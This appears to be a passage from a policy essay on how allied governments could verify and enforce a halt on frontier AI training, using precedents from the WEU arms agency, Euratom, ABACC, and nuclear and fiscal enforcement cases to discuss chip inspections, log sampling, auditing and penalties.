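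Insiders are probably the best protection against a secret American project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still went 14 years without a senior defector. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. A secret AI project could be much smaller, especially now that AI helps to build new AI.

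A forbidden training run might not change a data centre's electricity use much, because the centre would keep serving users during a halt. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power consumption what chips are doing, and that a hidden data centre might also be hard to find. They would instead track chips from the factory.

Congressional oversight worked in the case of Clear Vision, but allies could not see it. The project became controversial after the CIA briefed White House officials and the congressional intelligence committees, and the agency did not ask for more money. Allies learned about the project from a newspaper. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman's committee asked about the Manhattan Project's enormous plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to stop.

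Legislators sometimes speak out. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a public hearing that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. But current oversight of military AI seems thin. In October senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Members of Congress who learned of a secret project might also approve of it.

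**Companies and investors.** Shareholders would notice if a company spent billions on training that brought in no revenue, but not if the government paid for it. American securities rules let companies leave classified information out of their filings, and shareholders would gain if a secret project succeeded. A company's refusal to take part might only delay the project. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic on its classified networks within months because competitors were willing to do the work.

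### What Washington could offer

The United States could open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart say the inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras. One objection is that they might steal model weights or find out what the military is computing. But if Washington exempted its classified sites, it would recreate the dilemma of 2001, since allies would worry about those sites most. Letting inspectors measure only chips and cabling there would protect the code. If Washington refused even that, I doubt its other promises would do much to reassure allies.

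Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, could watch the companies. They would reassure allies only if the allies chose some of them. But an evaluator with an employee's access would learn how the best models are trained, and security checks could not stop her from taking home that knowledge, which would be very valuable if the halt collapsed. Washington might therefore accept only British evaluators, for example, and South Korea would have to trust Britain. The US government would also need to exempt foreign evaluators from controls like the June order, which shut out even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Evaluators inside a company also could not see what the Pentagon did with a copy of its model.

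Under joint custody, the United States and its allies would lock up the chips not needed for inference, and none of them could use the chips without the others' consent. American commanders would object that an ally could withhold the chips in a war. Fried argues that the Pentagon fought Anthropic largely because it would not let a supplier decide when the military could use a critical system, and it would be unlikely to give South Korea a power it had refused Anthropic. A weaker version might be acceptable, in which the allies would have no veto but an alarm in their capitals would warn them if the United States took the chips back.

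Washington could also let anyone with a security clearance report forbidden training directly to the coalition without risking prison. A hostile agent could use this channel to pass on other secrets, and foreign spies would certainly target the office receiving the reports. Limiting reports to a project's location and size would reduce the danger.

Finally, Congress could write the halt into a public law that covers every agency and has no exemption for defensive research. The law could require the president and the head of each agency to certify every year that they had looked for forbidden projects and found none, so that a president could not claim ignorance of one. The security objection is that China would know exactly which work the United States had given up. Passing the law would probably be harder than answering that objection. A later Congress could repeal the law, but the allies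 would know.

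## How allies could inspect one another

Allies have inspected one another's weapons depots and nuclear plants since the 1950s, though foreign inspectors in an American data centre would be new. The most useful precedents are the Western European Union's arms control agency, Euratom, and a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil. They show that governments will let a neighbour's inspectors into sensitive sites, but that powerful members tend to keep inspectors out of their own military programmes.

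### The Western European Union's arms inspectors

In October 1954, nine years after the war, France and its neighbours agreed to let West Germany rearm. To make this tolerable, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments under their defence organisation, the Western European Union (WEU). The agency had to confirm that West Germany was keeping its promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also had to check that no member held more heavy weapons on the European mainland than the members had agreed. All the members accepted this second check, so West Germany was not the only country subject to inspection.

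The inspectors had strong formal powers. The treaty gave them "free access on demand" to factories and depots, and let the member governments rule on breaches by majority vote (FCDO, 1955). The agency's regulations let its director tell national authorities not to warn a site in advance (Tractatenblad, 1960).

In practice the agency needed a private company's consent to enter its factory. A 1957 convention would have given surprise visits a proper legal basis, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1961). But all seven members had to ratify it, and one still had not by the end of 1971. National authorities always knew of a visit in advance. After a visit to a French missile factory in 1975, a senior agency official advised giving at least 24 hours' warning, because the factory had not had time to prepare its production figures.

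The agency had a small staff of about 50, including some 20 weapons experts, and had carried out around 850 inspections in 15 years, according to *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments, 1971). Governments filled in a questionnaire each year, and a team of three then compared the answers with a depot's ledgers and counted the weapons. One of the three spoke the local language and was usually a citizen of the inspected country. *L'activité de l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'U.E.O* (Western European Union, 1972) counts 468 inspections from 1966 to 1971 and puts the agency's net cost in 1971 at 4.3 million francs, then less than $800,000.

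The inspectors made 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962, six of them at missile depots or units, and declared themselves satisfied, according to Hansard (1963). France and Britain were the difficult members. The agency had no authority in Britain, and the British government argued that its depots in mainland Europe belonged to NATO, so only NATO could inspect them. France refused all checks on its nuclear weapons. It also opposed hiring a nuclear expert in 1959, and the agency still had none in 1967. In 1968 the agency was not checking atomic weapons at all, according to Hansard (1968).

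The ban's wording also left a gap, because West Germany had promised only not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory and could still help make them elsewhere. The historian Raflik recounts in *Arms control* that France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret agreement on military cooperation in November 1957 and told the WEU only afterwards. An AI halt with the same wording would let a member's company train a forbidden model in a country outside the coalition.

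Raflik nevertheless credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, which was its main political purpose, even though it never inspected a nuclear warhead. Restoring trust would not be enough for a halt coalition, because an uninspected laboratory would be as dangerous in France as in Germany.

### Euratom and the civil nuclear industry

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has inspected civil nuclear sites since 1960. Its inspectors are permanent officials of the European Commission with security clearances, and their powers are stronger than the WEU agency's. They may go anywhere at any time and see any data or person, as needed to track the nuclear material. A government can send an escort, but the escort may not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection.

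In 2016 more than 130 inspectors made 1,167 visits, almost a tenth unannounced. They monitored about 700 installations and checked roughly 9,000 sets of accounts a year. They conducted about 60 percent of the inspections jointly with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shares the equipment costs and reaches its own conclusions.

Euratom has sometimes enforced its rules strictly against companies in its own member states. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel plant under outside administration for several months after the plant mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. In 2004 the Commission took formal action over an old storage pond at Sellafield in England, where radiation and murky water kept inspectors from verifying the contents.

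The main gap in Euratom's inspections is military material. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) describes the inspections as covering civil material and facilities, so they excluded the British weapons programme while Britain was a member, and they still exclude the French one. The IAEA does not close this gap, because in France and Britain it inspects only facilities that the government has offered, and the government can withdraw material from inspection.

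Euratom also changes its rules slowly. The Commission proposed replacing its 2005 reporting rules in December 2023, and the new rules took effect in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The governments' talks were mainly about how much inspection to allow (Pacheco, 2024). AI inspectors could not wait 20 years for a revision, or even the 19 months this one took.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The IAEA has inspected alongside ABACC since 1994.

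Each country appoints half of the agency's officers, and the top two posts swap between the countries every year. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry, and the agency calls them up for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) argues that this experience makes them more effective. Of the 100 inspectors on the agency's list in 2024, 55 went on missions. They made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and another 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. Between visits, the agency relied on 1,265 seals and 47 cameras. It found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

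The agreement allows special arrangements for submarine fuel, which could take material out of ordinary inspection for long periods, and Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Both countries have also long declined to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to places a government has not declared.

The 2025 figures in the table come from ABACC.

| | WEU agency | Euratom | ABACC |
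|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | About 20 experts | More than 130 officials (2016) | 98, part-time (2025) |
| Inspections a year | 78 on average (1966–71) | 1,167 (2016) | 119 (2025) |
| Who visits | A team that usually includes a citizen of the country visited | EU officials of many nationalities | Citizens of the other country |
| Second inspectorate | NATO, for forces under its command | IAEA | IAEA |
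| Main gap | French nuclear weapons, all sites in Britain | Military material | Submarine fuel, undeclared sites |

### The steps of an AI inspection

A halt coalition could borrow the order of work from these agencies, which start with a declaration and then test it.

1. **Declare.** Each member lists its AI chips by serial number, with their owner and location, and describes the power supply and cabling of each site.
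2. **Compare with sales records.** Coalition staff match the list against the records of chip designers, server makers and customs offices. Most of these are in other countries, so a member that wanted to hide chips would need foreign companies to falsify their books too.
3. **Visit.** Inspectors count the chips, check serial numbers, seal the racks and install cameras. Some visits come without warning.
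4. **Sample the work.** The operator keeps a log of what each chip has done. Inspectors pick entries at random and test whether they are true.
5. **Interview staff.** Engineers and technicians answer questions privately, without their managers. Inspectors compare the answers with the log and ask about research as well, since a new training method may leave no trace in a chip count.
6. **Resolve discrepancies.** The operator gets a few days to explain any mismatch, while the chips concerned stand idle. If the explanation fails, the inspectors report to all members at once, and the members decide on a response.

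The last step differs from WEU practice because a suspected member's chips have to stop before it explains itself. The WEU treaty let the governments allow as much time as they liked for an explanation, but here the suspect could use that time to finish a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods that could support these steps and concluded that most need years of research before anyone can use them. Physical access can often take their place. The table sorts the main methods by how ready they are.

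| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Declared chips have not left the site | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | What staff have been working on | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups cannot train one large model together | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of logged work | The log is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
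| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip did, without revealing secrets | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips are where the owner says | Needs better protection against tampering |

Inspection is harder when training is spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over a network, so inspectors would have to watch medium-sized data centres too. They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only a verdict. This may be more feasible now that AI is much more capable than when they wrote, but both sides would still need a way to check that nobody had tampered with the system.

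Staffing would also limit inspections. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Keeping two inspectors at a site day and night takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave, so an inspectorate the size of Euratom's could cover only 13 data centres that way. Most monitoring would have to rely on cameras and slow cabling.

### A data centre declared for inference

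Suppose a South Korean company declares a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and says it uses them only for inference. Sales records show it bought 10,400. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, even the 400 undeclared chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 29 days. The company says those chips broke and it returned them to the supplier. The supplier confirms 350 returns, and inspectors find the other 50 in a storeroom.

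Inspectors at the site check the cabling. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which groups of 128 chips have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything outside. A single group could still pass the limit in about 90 days, so inspectors would also look for any group that had stopped serving users for weeks.

They then check the log. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A forbidden run of 10^24 operations needs about 278,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 percent of that total. If the company can prove what its chips did for 97 percent of the month, the other 3 percent is too small to hide the run.

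But a patient cheat could spread the run over a year. It would then take up only 0.3 percent of the chip-hours, and a company that left 3 percent unexplained every month could fit in nine such runs. Nobody can realistically account for 99.7 percent of a data centre's work, so the inspectors sample the log instead. If a share f of the entries is false and they test n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

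1 − (1 − f)^n

Testing 77 entries a month gives a 95 percent chance of catching a run that the company packs into one month (f = 3.9 percent). If the company spreads the run over a year, the chance of catching it is almost the same by the end of the year and 77 percent by the middle, when the model would be only half trained. Steady sampling therefore works quite well against slow cheating but badly against fast cheating. The whole data centre could finish the run in 28 hours, long before the next sample, so the slow cabling has to prevent that.

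These figures assume that a test always recognises a false entry. If it recognised only half of them, the inspectors would need about twice as many samples. The tests are also the least developed part of the procedure. To test an entry, somebody has to rerun the same model on the same input and compare the results, and this has to happen in a place where neither side fears theft or fraud. Until such a place exists, inspectors might have to rely on the cabling, the cameras and the interviews, and ask operators to switch off chips they cannot vouch for.

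### What a rival's inspectors would learn

Suppose the inspectors come from Japan, whose companies compete with South Korea's. They need to see serial numbers, cabling, power readings, the log and the sampled work. The serial numbers reveal little except how many chips the company owns. The log is more sensitive because it shows how demand rises and falls and how many answers each chip produces, which a competitor could use to estimate the company's costs. Memory use reveals the model's approximate size. The sampled work may contain customers' private messages, and repeating it requires the model's weights, which a thief could copy in minutes. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks as a drawback of their treaty.

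Inspection agreements usually protect a host's secrets through managed access, which lets the host hide anything the inspectors don't need if it settles their doubts in some other way. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect their design. After months of argument with the IAEA, it agreed to let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves, but not the centrifuges themselves. The IAEA could accept this largely because inspectors could measure the uranium that went in and came out. A computation produces no material that inspectors could measure this way, so AI inspectors who accepted a similar screen would need more samples in return.

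At the Korean site, inspectors could use only equipment that stayed in the building. A sealed computer could repeat the sampled work, report whether the result matched the log, and then erase everything. Each side might suspect the other of tampering with that computer. For the secure processors on chips, Aarne and Petrie propose that each side build its own, and that the device lock itself if the two processors give different results. They think this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. The same method could work for the sealed computer.

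Mixed teams would reduce the risk further. A Japanese inspector could count chips and check cables, while a Dutch colleague and a permanent coalition official handled the log and the samples. Japan would learn the verdict and could demand a second sample, but its inspector would never see how the Korean company served its users.

Drawing inspectors from industry, as ABACC does, would be risky for AI, because a Japanese engineer might inspect a Korean data centre and then go straight back to a competing laboratory. Permanent officials like Euratom's seem safer, perhaps with a ban on joining an AI company for two years after they leave. The coalition would have to pay them well, since the people best able to spot a hidden training run could earn far more by building models.

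Legal protection for companies should also be in place before the first inspection. Current Euratom rules tell the European Commission to make every effort to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The WEU's 1957 convention would have gone further by letting companies claim damages for harm from an inspection, but it never took effect because a ratification was missing, and companies kept their right to refuse entry. If an AI coalition leaves compensation for later, its inspectors could also end up needing companies' consent to enter.

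### Cooperation among national AI institutes

Governments have some experience testing AI models together. In November 2024 several of them formed a network of national AI safety institutes, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Members tested the same models in joint exercises and found that small differences in method, such as the number of attempts allowed, could change a model's score. Allied inspectors would need common procedures too, or careful Japanese and British teams might still disagree about the same data centre.

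In 2026 the bigger problem was access, as the EU's long wait for Mythos showed. Even close partners could test a model only when its developer, and sometimes the US government, agreed. Inspectors verifying a halt would need a right of entry that neither could refuse.

Testing a finished model is also a different task from proving that nobody is training a new one. The institutes' skills would be most useful for helping inspectors decide whether the model in a data centre is the declared one or a stronger successor. Scher and Thiergart describe running this check in a protected area inside a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run. They expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

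### Whether allies would go easy on one another

Inspectors may not look very hard at their allies. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a guide to the archives of the Western European Union (WEU), gives several examples from France. In 1958 the WEU's arms control agency reported that its relations with the French authorities had been most friendly, but only because it had accepted the limits they imposed. In 1970 its staff noticed that France had not declared some Mirage fighters built for Israel, and the proposed response was to informally invite France to supply the missing data. In 1975 inspectors asked to see the Pluton, a nuclear missile, and the French factory refused. By 1979 the agency was complaining internally that it regularly inspected similar equipment in countries other than France. By 1981 Britain wanted fewer inspections in order to save money.

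The cause was probably the inspectors' position more than their manners. They reported to a council of the same governments they inspected, and no government wanted a public quarrel with France over a treaty written mainly to restrain Germany. An AI inspectorate would be in a similar position if a member's vote, chips or troops mattered to the others.

Governments are most reluctant to inspect an ally when they have to request the inspection, because a request amounts to an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but in the treaty's first 25 years none did. If inspections were assigned by lottery, Germany, for example, could be inspected without the Netherlands having to accuse it.

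Rivalry also gives allies good reason to inspect each other closely, as it did for Argentina and Brazil and might for Japan and South Korea. But the clean record of ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, doesn't prove that its inspectors are strict, since either honest countries or lenient inspectors could explain it.

An outside body could audit the inspectors to find out whether allies' inspections of one another work. It would repeat some inspections without telling the first team. With the operator's help, it would also plant errors, such as a few false serial numbers or a mislabelled job in the log. If the allied team found 18 of 20 planted errors, members could use that rate as a rough estimate of the chance of detection when setting penalties. If it found only five, they would know that their inspections were too weak to rely on.

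The IAEA does part of this work for Euratom and ABACC by inspecting alongside them and drawing its own conclusions. AI has no equivalent body, and a coalition might need auditors before the institution proposed in the September call could be set up. The coalition could recruit them from countries, such as Switzerland, that have no frontier developer and depend little on its leading members. Chinese auditors would have the strongest motive to find fault, so members would be least willing to admit them.

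An auditor can correct lenient inspectors but, as the IAEA's position in France shows, cannot inspect sites the treaty exempts. If members exempted military data centres from the first inspection, the audit would miss them too, so the coalition would have to open those sites to both inspectors and auditors. The audit would matter most at American sites, because the allies have doubts about secret American work.

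## Punishing a member that breaks the agreement

When inspectors report a breach, the other members have to decide whether to punish a partner they still need. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up work on nuclear weapons by threatening to withhold things they could hardly get elsewhere. But partners did not punish South Korea when it broke nuclear rules again on a small scale, or France and Germany when they broke the EU's budget rules.

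### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that Washington might abandon him and started a secret nuclear weapons programme, the 890 Project. He turned to France, which agreed to sell him a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, traces how American diplomats worked this out from late 1974.

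Washington approached the other suppliers before it confronted Park. Canada was selling South Korea a reactor and used the sale to press Seoul to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Seoul did in April 1975. A French official said France would accept a cancellation if somebody reimbursed the company building the plant. The Americans then asked Seoul to cancel the plant. In September the acting foreign minister refused, arguing that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing.

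The United States had three levers:

- **Credit.** A State Department memorandum released by the National Security Archive proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American loans for its second power reactor.
- **Reactor fuel.** The first reactor needed an American licence for its fuel. Lodal and Elliott, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, advised that giving up the plant would improve the chances of approval.
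- **Troops.** Another memorandum in the National Security Archive warned that the plant could make it hard to keep up American public support for defending South Korea.

Even with these advantages, American officials hesitated. Sneider, the ambassador in Seoul, had called for a "direct, early, and firm" approach in the spring, but in a later cable he was reluctant to force a confrontation with Park. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits American pressure combined with Canadian and French help.

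Park did not easily give up his ambition to build a nuclear bomb. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the United States threatened to break off the alliance over South Korea's nuclear efforts, especially those after 1975. Meanwhile, President Carter's plan to withdraw more troops gave Park another reason to want a bomb, but Carter later dropped the plan.

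### Taiwan's broken promise

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor like the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. In 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the United States that it would not do so. American officials then made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory.

Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor, and Taiwan complied. It depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and nuclear plants supplied about half of its electricity. The first round of pressure had produced only about a decade of partial compliance, and the second round depended on Chang's information.

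### When threats against allies work

Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. It argues that protection alone may not restrain an ally, because the ally can never be sure the protector will stay. The protector also has to threaten to leave if the ally keeps pursuing nuclear weapons, and promise to stay if it stops. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

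The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds this persuasive in *Article Review 50* (2016). He repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Britain and France went on to build them. But he asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived after President Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would control together, even though American troops remained.

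Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. States that fear sanctions never start, so the ones that do start are mostly those willing to endure them. Taiwan, which gave up its programme in 1988, looks like an exception, perhaps because it depended so heavily on the United States. This favours agreeing on the penalties for breaking a halt before any member has a forbidden project to defend.

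Dependence on imports also makes a member easier to punish. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that civil nuclear programmes make states more vulnerable to sanctions. Similarly, a country whose AI industry runs on imported chips has more to lose from sanctions than one without an AI industry.

American threats would therefore probably work best against South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. They would work less well against France, which has its own nuclear weapons, and no ally could make a comparable threat against the United States. Threats of abandonment can also backfire, as when Park began his nuclear programme after an American troop withdrawal.

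### The experiments South Korea did not declare

In 2000, scientists at a South Korean state institute used lasers to enrich uranium, which means raising its proportion of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that they produced 200 milligrams, with an average of 10 percent uranium-235 and a maximum of 77 percent. In 1982, other scientists had extracted a small amount of plutonium from fuel that South Korea later reported as never having been inside a working reactor.

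South Korea should have declared all of this. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. It also twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre. It disclosed the enrichment in August 2004, after a new protocol required fuller declarations, and said the government had only just found out. A diplomat told the Arms Control Association that senior officials had probably known, because the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment.

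The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. After South Korea failed to report nuclear experiments, the board instead agreed on a chairman's statement on 26 November 2004 (IAEA, 2004). The statement called the failure a matter of "serious concern" but noted the small quantities of nuclear material and welcomed the country's cooperation. The board adopted no resolution and made no formal finding of non-compliance. None of the 21 countries that spoke favoured referral, according to a South Korean minister quoted in China Daily's *South Korea appeals to IAEA over nuclear experiments* (2004). The United States praised South Korea while pressing for Iran's referral, and one diplomat from a non-aligned country complained that "allies of the U.S. can do what they want".

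The case for leniency was reasonable. South Korea's experiments yielded about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, while the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency later concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The International Atomic Energy Agency board's decision not to refer South Korea to the UN Security Council weakened the rules. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), written by the agency's former head of inspections, calls the decision an "unfortunate precedent" with partly political motives. South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and referral would have been embarrassing. The board treated Egypt just as leniently in 2005, and Iran used the inconsistency to argue that its own referral had no legal basis.

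The board could have found South Korea in breach without punishing it. Eight months earlier it had declared Libya non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, wanted similar treatment for South Korea, partly to show North Korea that honesty would be rewarded. Goldschmidt would treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. A halt coalition could adopt the same rule.

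### France, Germany and the 3 percent limit

EU rules limit a government's yearly deficit to 3 percent of national income. Germany insisted on strict enforcement in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit and expected to stay there. The European Commission recommended giving them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before fines.

On 25 November 2003, finance ministers of the euro countries rejected this and put the procedures against France and Germany on hold. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against the suspension. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Under the voting weights of the time, 60 votes counted in each case. The four objectors had 20, which left 40, exactly the two-thirds majority required.

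The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had not followed the required procedure. The court would not, however, force them to adopt the Commission's recommendations. Governments loosened the rules in 2005.

In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule for some fines, so that they take effect unless a qualified majority votes against them. This change alone might not have mattered in 2003, because the same 40 votes would have been just enough to block a penalty. If the EU had also barred France and Germany from voting on each other's case, opponents would have had only 30 of 50 votes, short of a qualified majority, and the penalty would have passed. A halt coalition would need both rules, since its largest members might be under suspicion at the same time.

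Reversing the vote moves the political pressure to whoever proposes the penalty. In 2016 ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, but the Commission then proposed fines of zero.

A member that expects leniency is also harder to deter. In the earlier worked example, a package of 20 units was enough to restrain a moderately worried member. If that member thought its allies would carry out the penalty only half the time, the package would have to be 40 units.

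### What the draft agreements provide

Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and are a last resort after measures such as sanctions and visa bans.

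Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself or a surprise inspection. But a member with credible evidence may take Protective Actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The threat of such actions might restrain two superpowers that fear each other. It would do little in an American-led group, because allies such as the Netherlands are not going to sabotage American data centres.

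A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan would therefore lose its most valuable factories. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

The middle-power proposal relies more on penalties fixed in advance. Its members would agree on red lines for dangerous AI research and on a response to crossing each one. The responses would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would act simultaneously, so the target could not single out one of them for retaliation. The penalties would apply to anyone doing dangerous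 research outside the agreement's system of checks, including the superpowers.

### Choosing penalties for a halt

The table applies these cases to a coalition led by the United States. Its entries are judgements.

| Choice | Who bears the cost of imposing it | Could allies use it against the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty | Every member that trades with the offender, including those that would rather forgive it | Only if Washington accepted the rule beforehand and then obeyed it |
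| Voted penalty | Mainly the governments that vote for it, through retaliation | Unlikely, because Washington could press them one by one |
| Graduated steps | Few costs at first, then rising trade losses | The early steps, probably |
| Stopping chip and equipment sales | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Yes, but it would work slowly |
| Switching off installed chips | Users of the offender's AI services | Yes, if the switches were already in place |
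| Cutting off AI models | American AI companies | No |
| Suspending membership | The other members, if the offender stops paying | Yes, at the risk of losing its money |
| Penalties on firms | The firm's customers, and governments that face retaliation | Yes, in the allies' own markets |

Members can choose more easily between automatic and voted penalties if they separate stopping the danger from punishing the offender. If inspectors have already had the suspect chips switched off, members can establish the facts before punishing anyone. The penalty could then take effect after two weeks unless two-thirds of the members with no case against them objected. Members could still block the penalty this way if a laboratory had made an honest mistake.

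The response should depend on how serious the breach is. A member that miscounted its chips might get extra inspections, while one that trained a model above the threshold should be penalized without a warning first. The coalition also has to lift penalties promptly once the member complies. Miller (2019) argues that relief from nuclear sanctions should be quick and meaningful, because otherwise a state gains little by giving in.

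If the United States broke the agreement, its allies could hurt it by refusing to sell the chip parts and machines that American AI companies cannot easily replace. But the United States already has a huge stock of chips. If they last five years and wear out evenly, only about a fifth would be lost in the first year of a complete cut-off, and a secret project could take what it needed from the rest. Taiwan has the most leverage but is probably the least able to use it, because it relies on American weapons.

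Scher and colleagues mention faster options. Members could install kill switches in one another's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. With licences, an ally would only have to withhold its approval, which is easier than starting a trade war. The United States would have to agree to this beforehand, and it would have good reason to hesitate, because a hacker or an angry ally could shut down AI services that American hospitals rely on.

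Only the United States could do much to punish a member by cutting off its access to AI models, since American companies have the strongest ones. The penalty would hurt ordinary users and, as the June cut-off did, convince politicians that their country needs its own model. It therefore seems a poor choice even against a guilty member.

A suspended member should lose its votes and compensation but remain subject to inspection, because otherwise suspension would free it to keep breaking the agreement. Suspending a large contributor also puts the coalition's funding at risk. The Council of Europe's assembly suspended Russia's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, and the assembly restored its rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

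Penalties on a company make sense when it has deceived its government, as Toshiba Machine did. They are less fair when the government ordered the conduct, as France did with its pipeline suppliers. Allies could fine an American AI company or bar it from their markets without formally accusing the US government, which makes this one of the more usable penalties against the United States. But President Trump threatened trade retaliation when the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025. A fine also would not affect a project inside the Pentagon.

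### Picking off members one at a time

One critic of the middle-power proposal objected that the United States could press the coalition's members separately and make early defection attractive. The proposal assumes that members will share the burden of retaliation, but Washington could offer one member a trade deal and threaten to withdraw American troops from another. One of the proposal's designers conceded that the first version had not dealt with this problem and suggested that very heavy penalties for defecting might help.

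The penalty for leaving depends on how many members remain to impose it. Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each can make a defector lose 3 units by cutting off trade. The first to leave would lose 27. If American pressure means each member loses 20 by staying, all ten stay. But if three leave anyway, perhaps after elections, the next would lose only 18, so it would leave too. Each further departure lowers the penalty for the rest. Heavy exit penalties might therefore hold a large coalition together but fail quickly once it began to shrink. They would also make governments more cautious about joining.

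An American-led halt would face the same tactic when its members voted on penalties. If the United States were the suspect, it could offer South Korea tariff relief and the UAE more chips in return for their votes. A secret ballot would make those votes harder to buy because Washington could not check how each country voted, but a government's own parliament could not check its vote either.

The middle-power proposal relies more on members' conviction than on penalties. Washington would struggle to tempt a government to defect if that government expected that superintelligence, even if everything went well, would leave its country subject to the United States.
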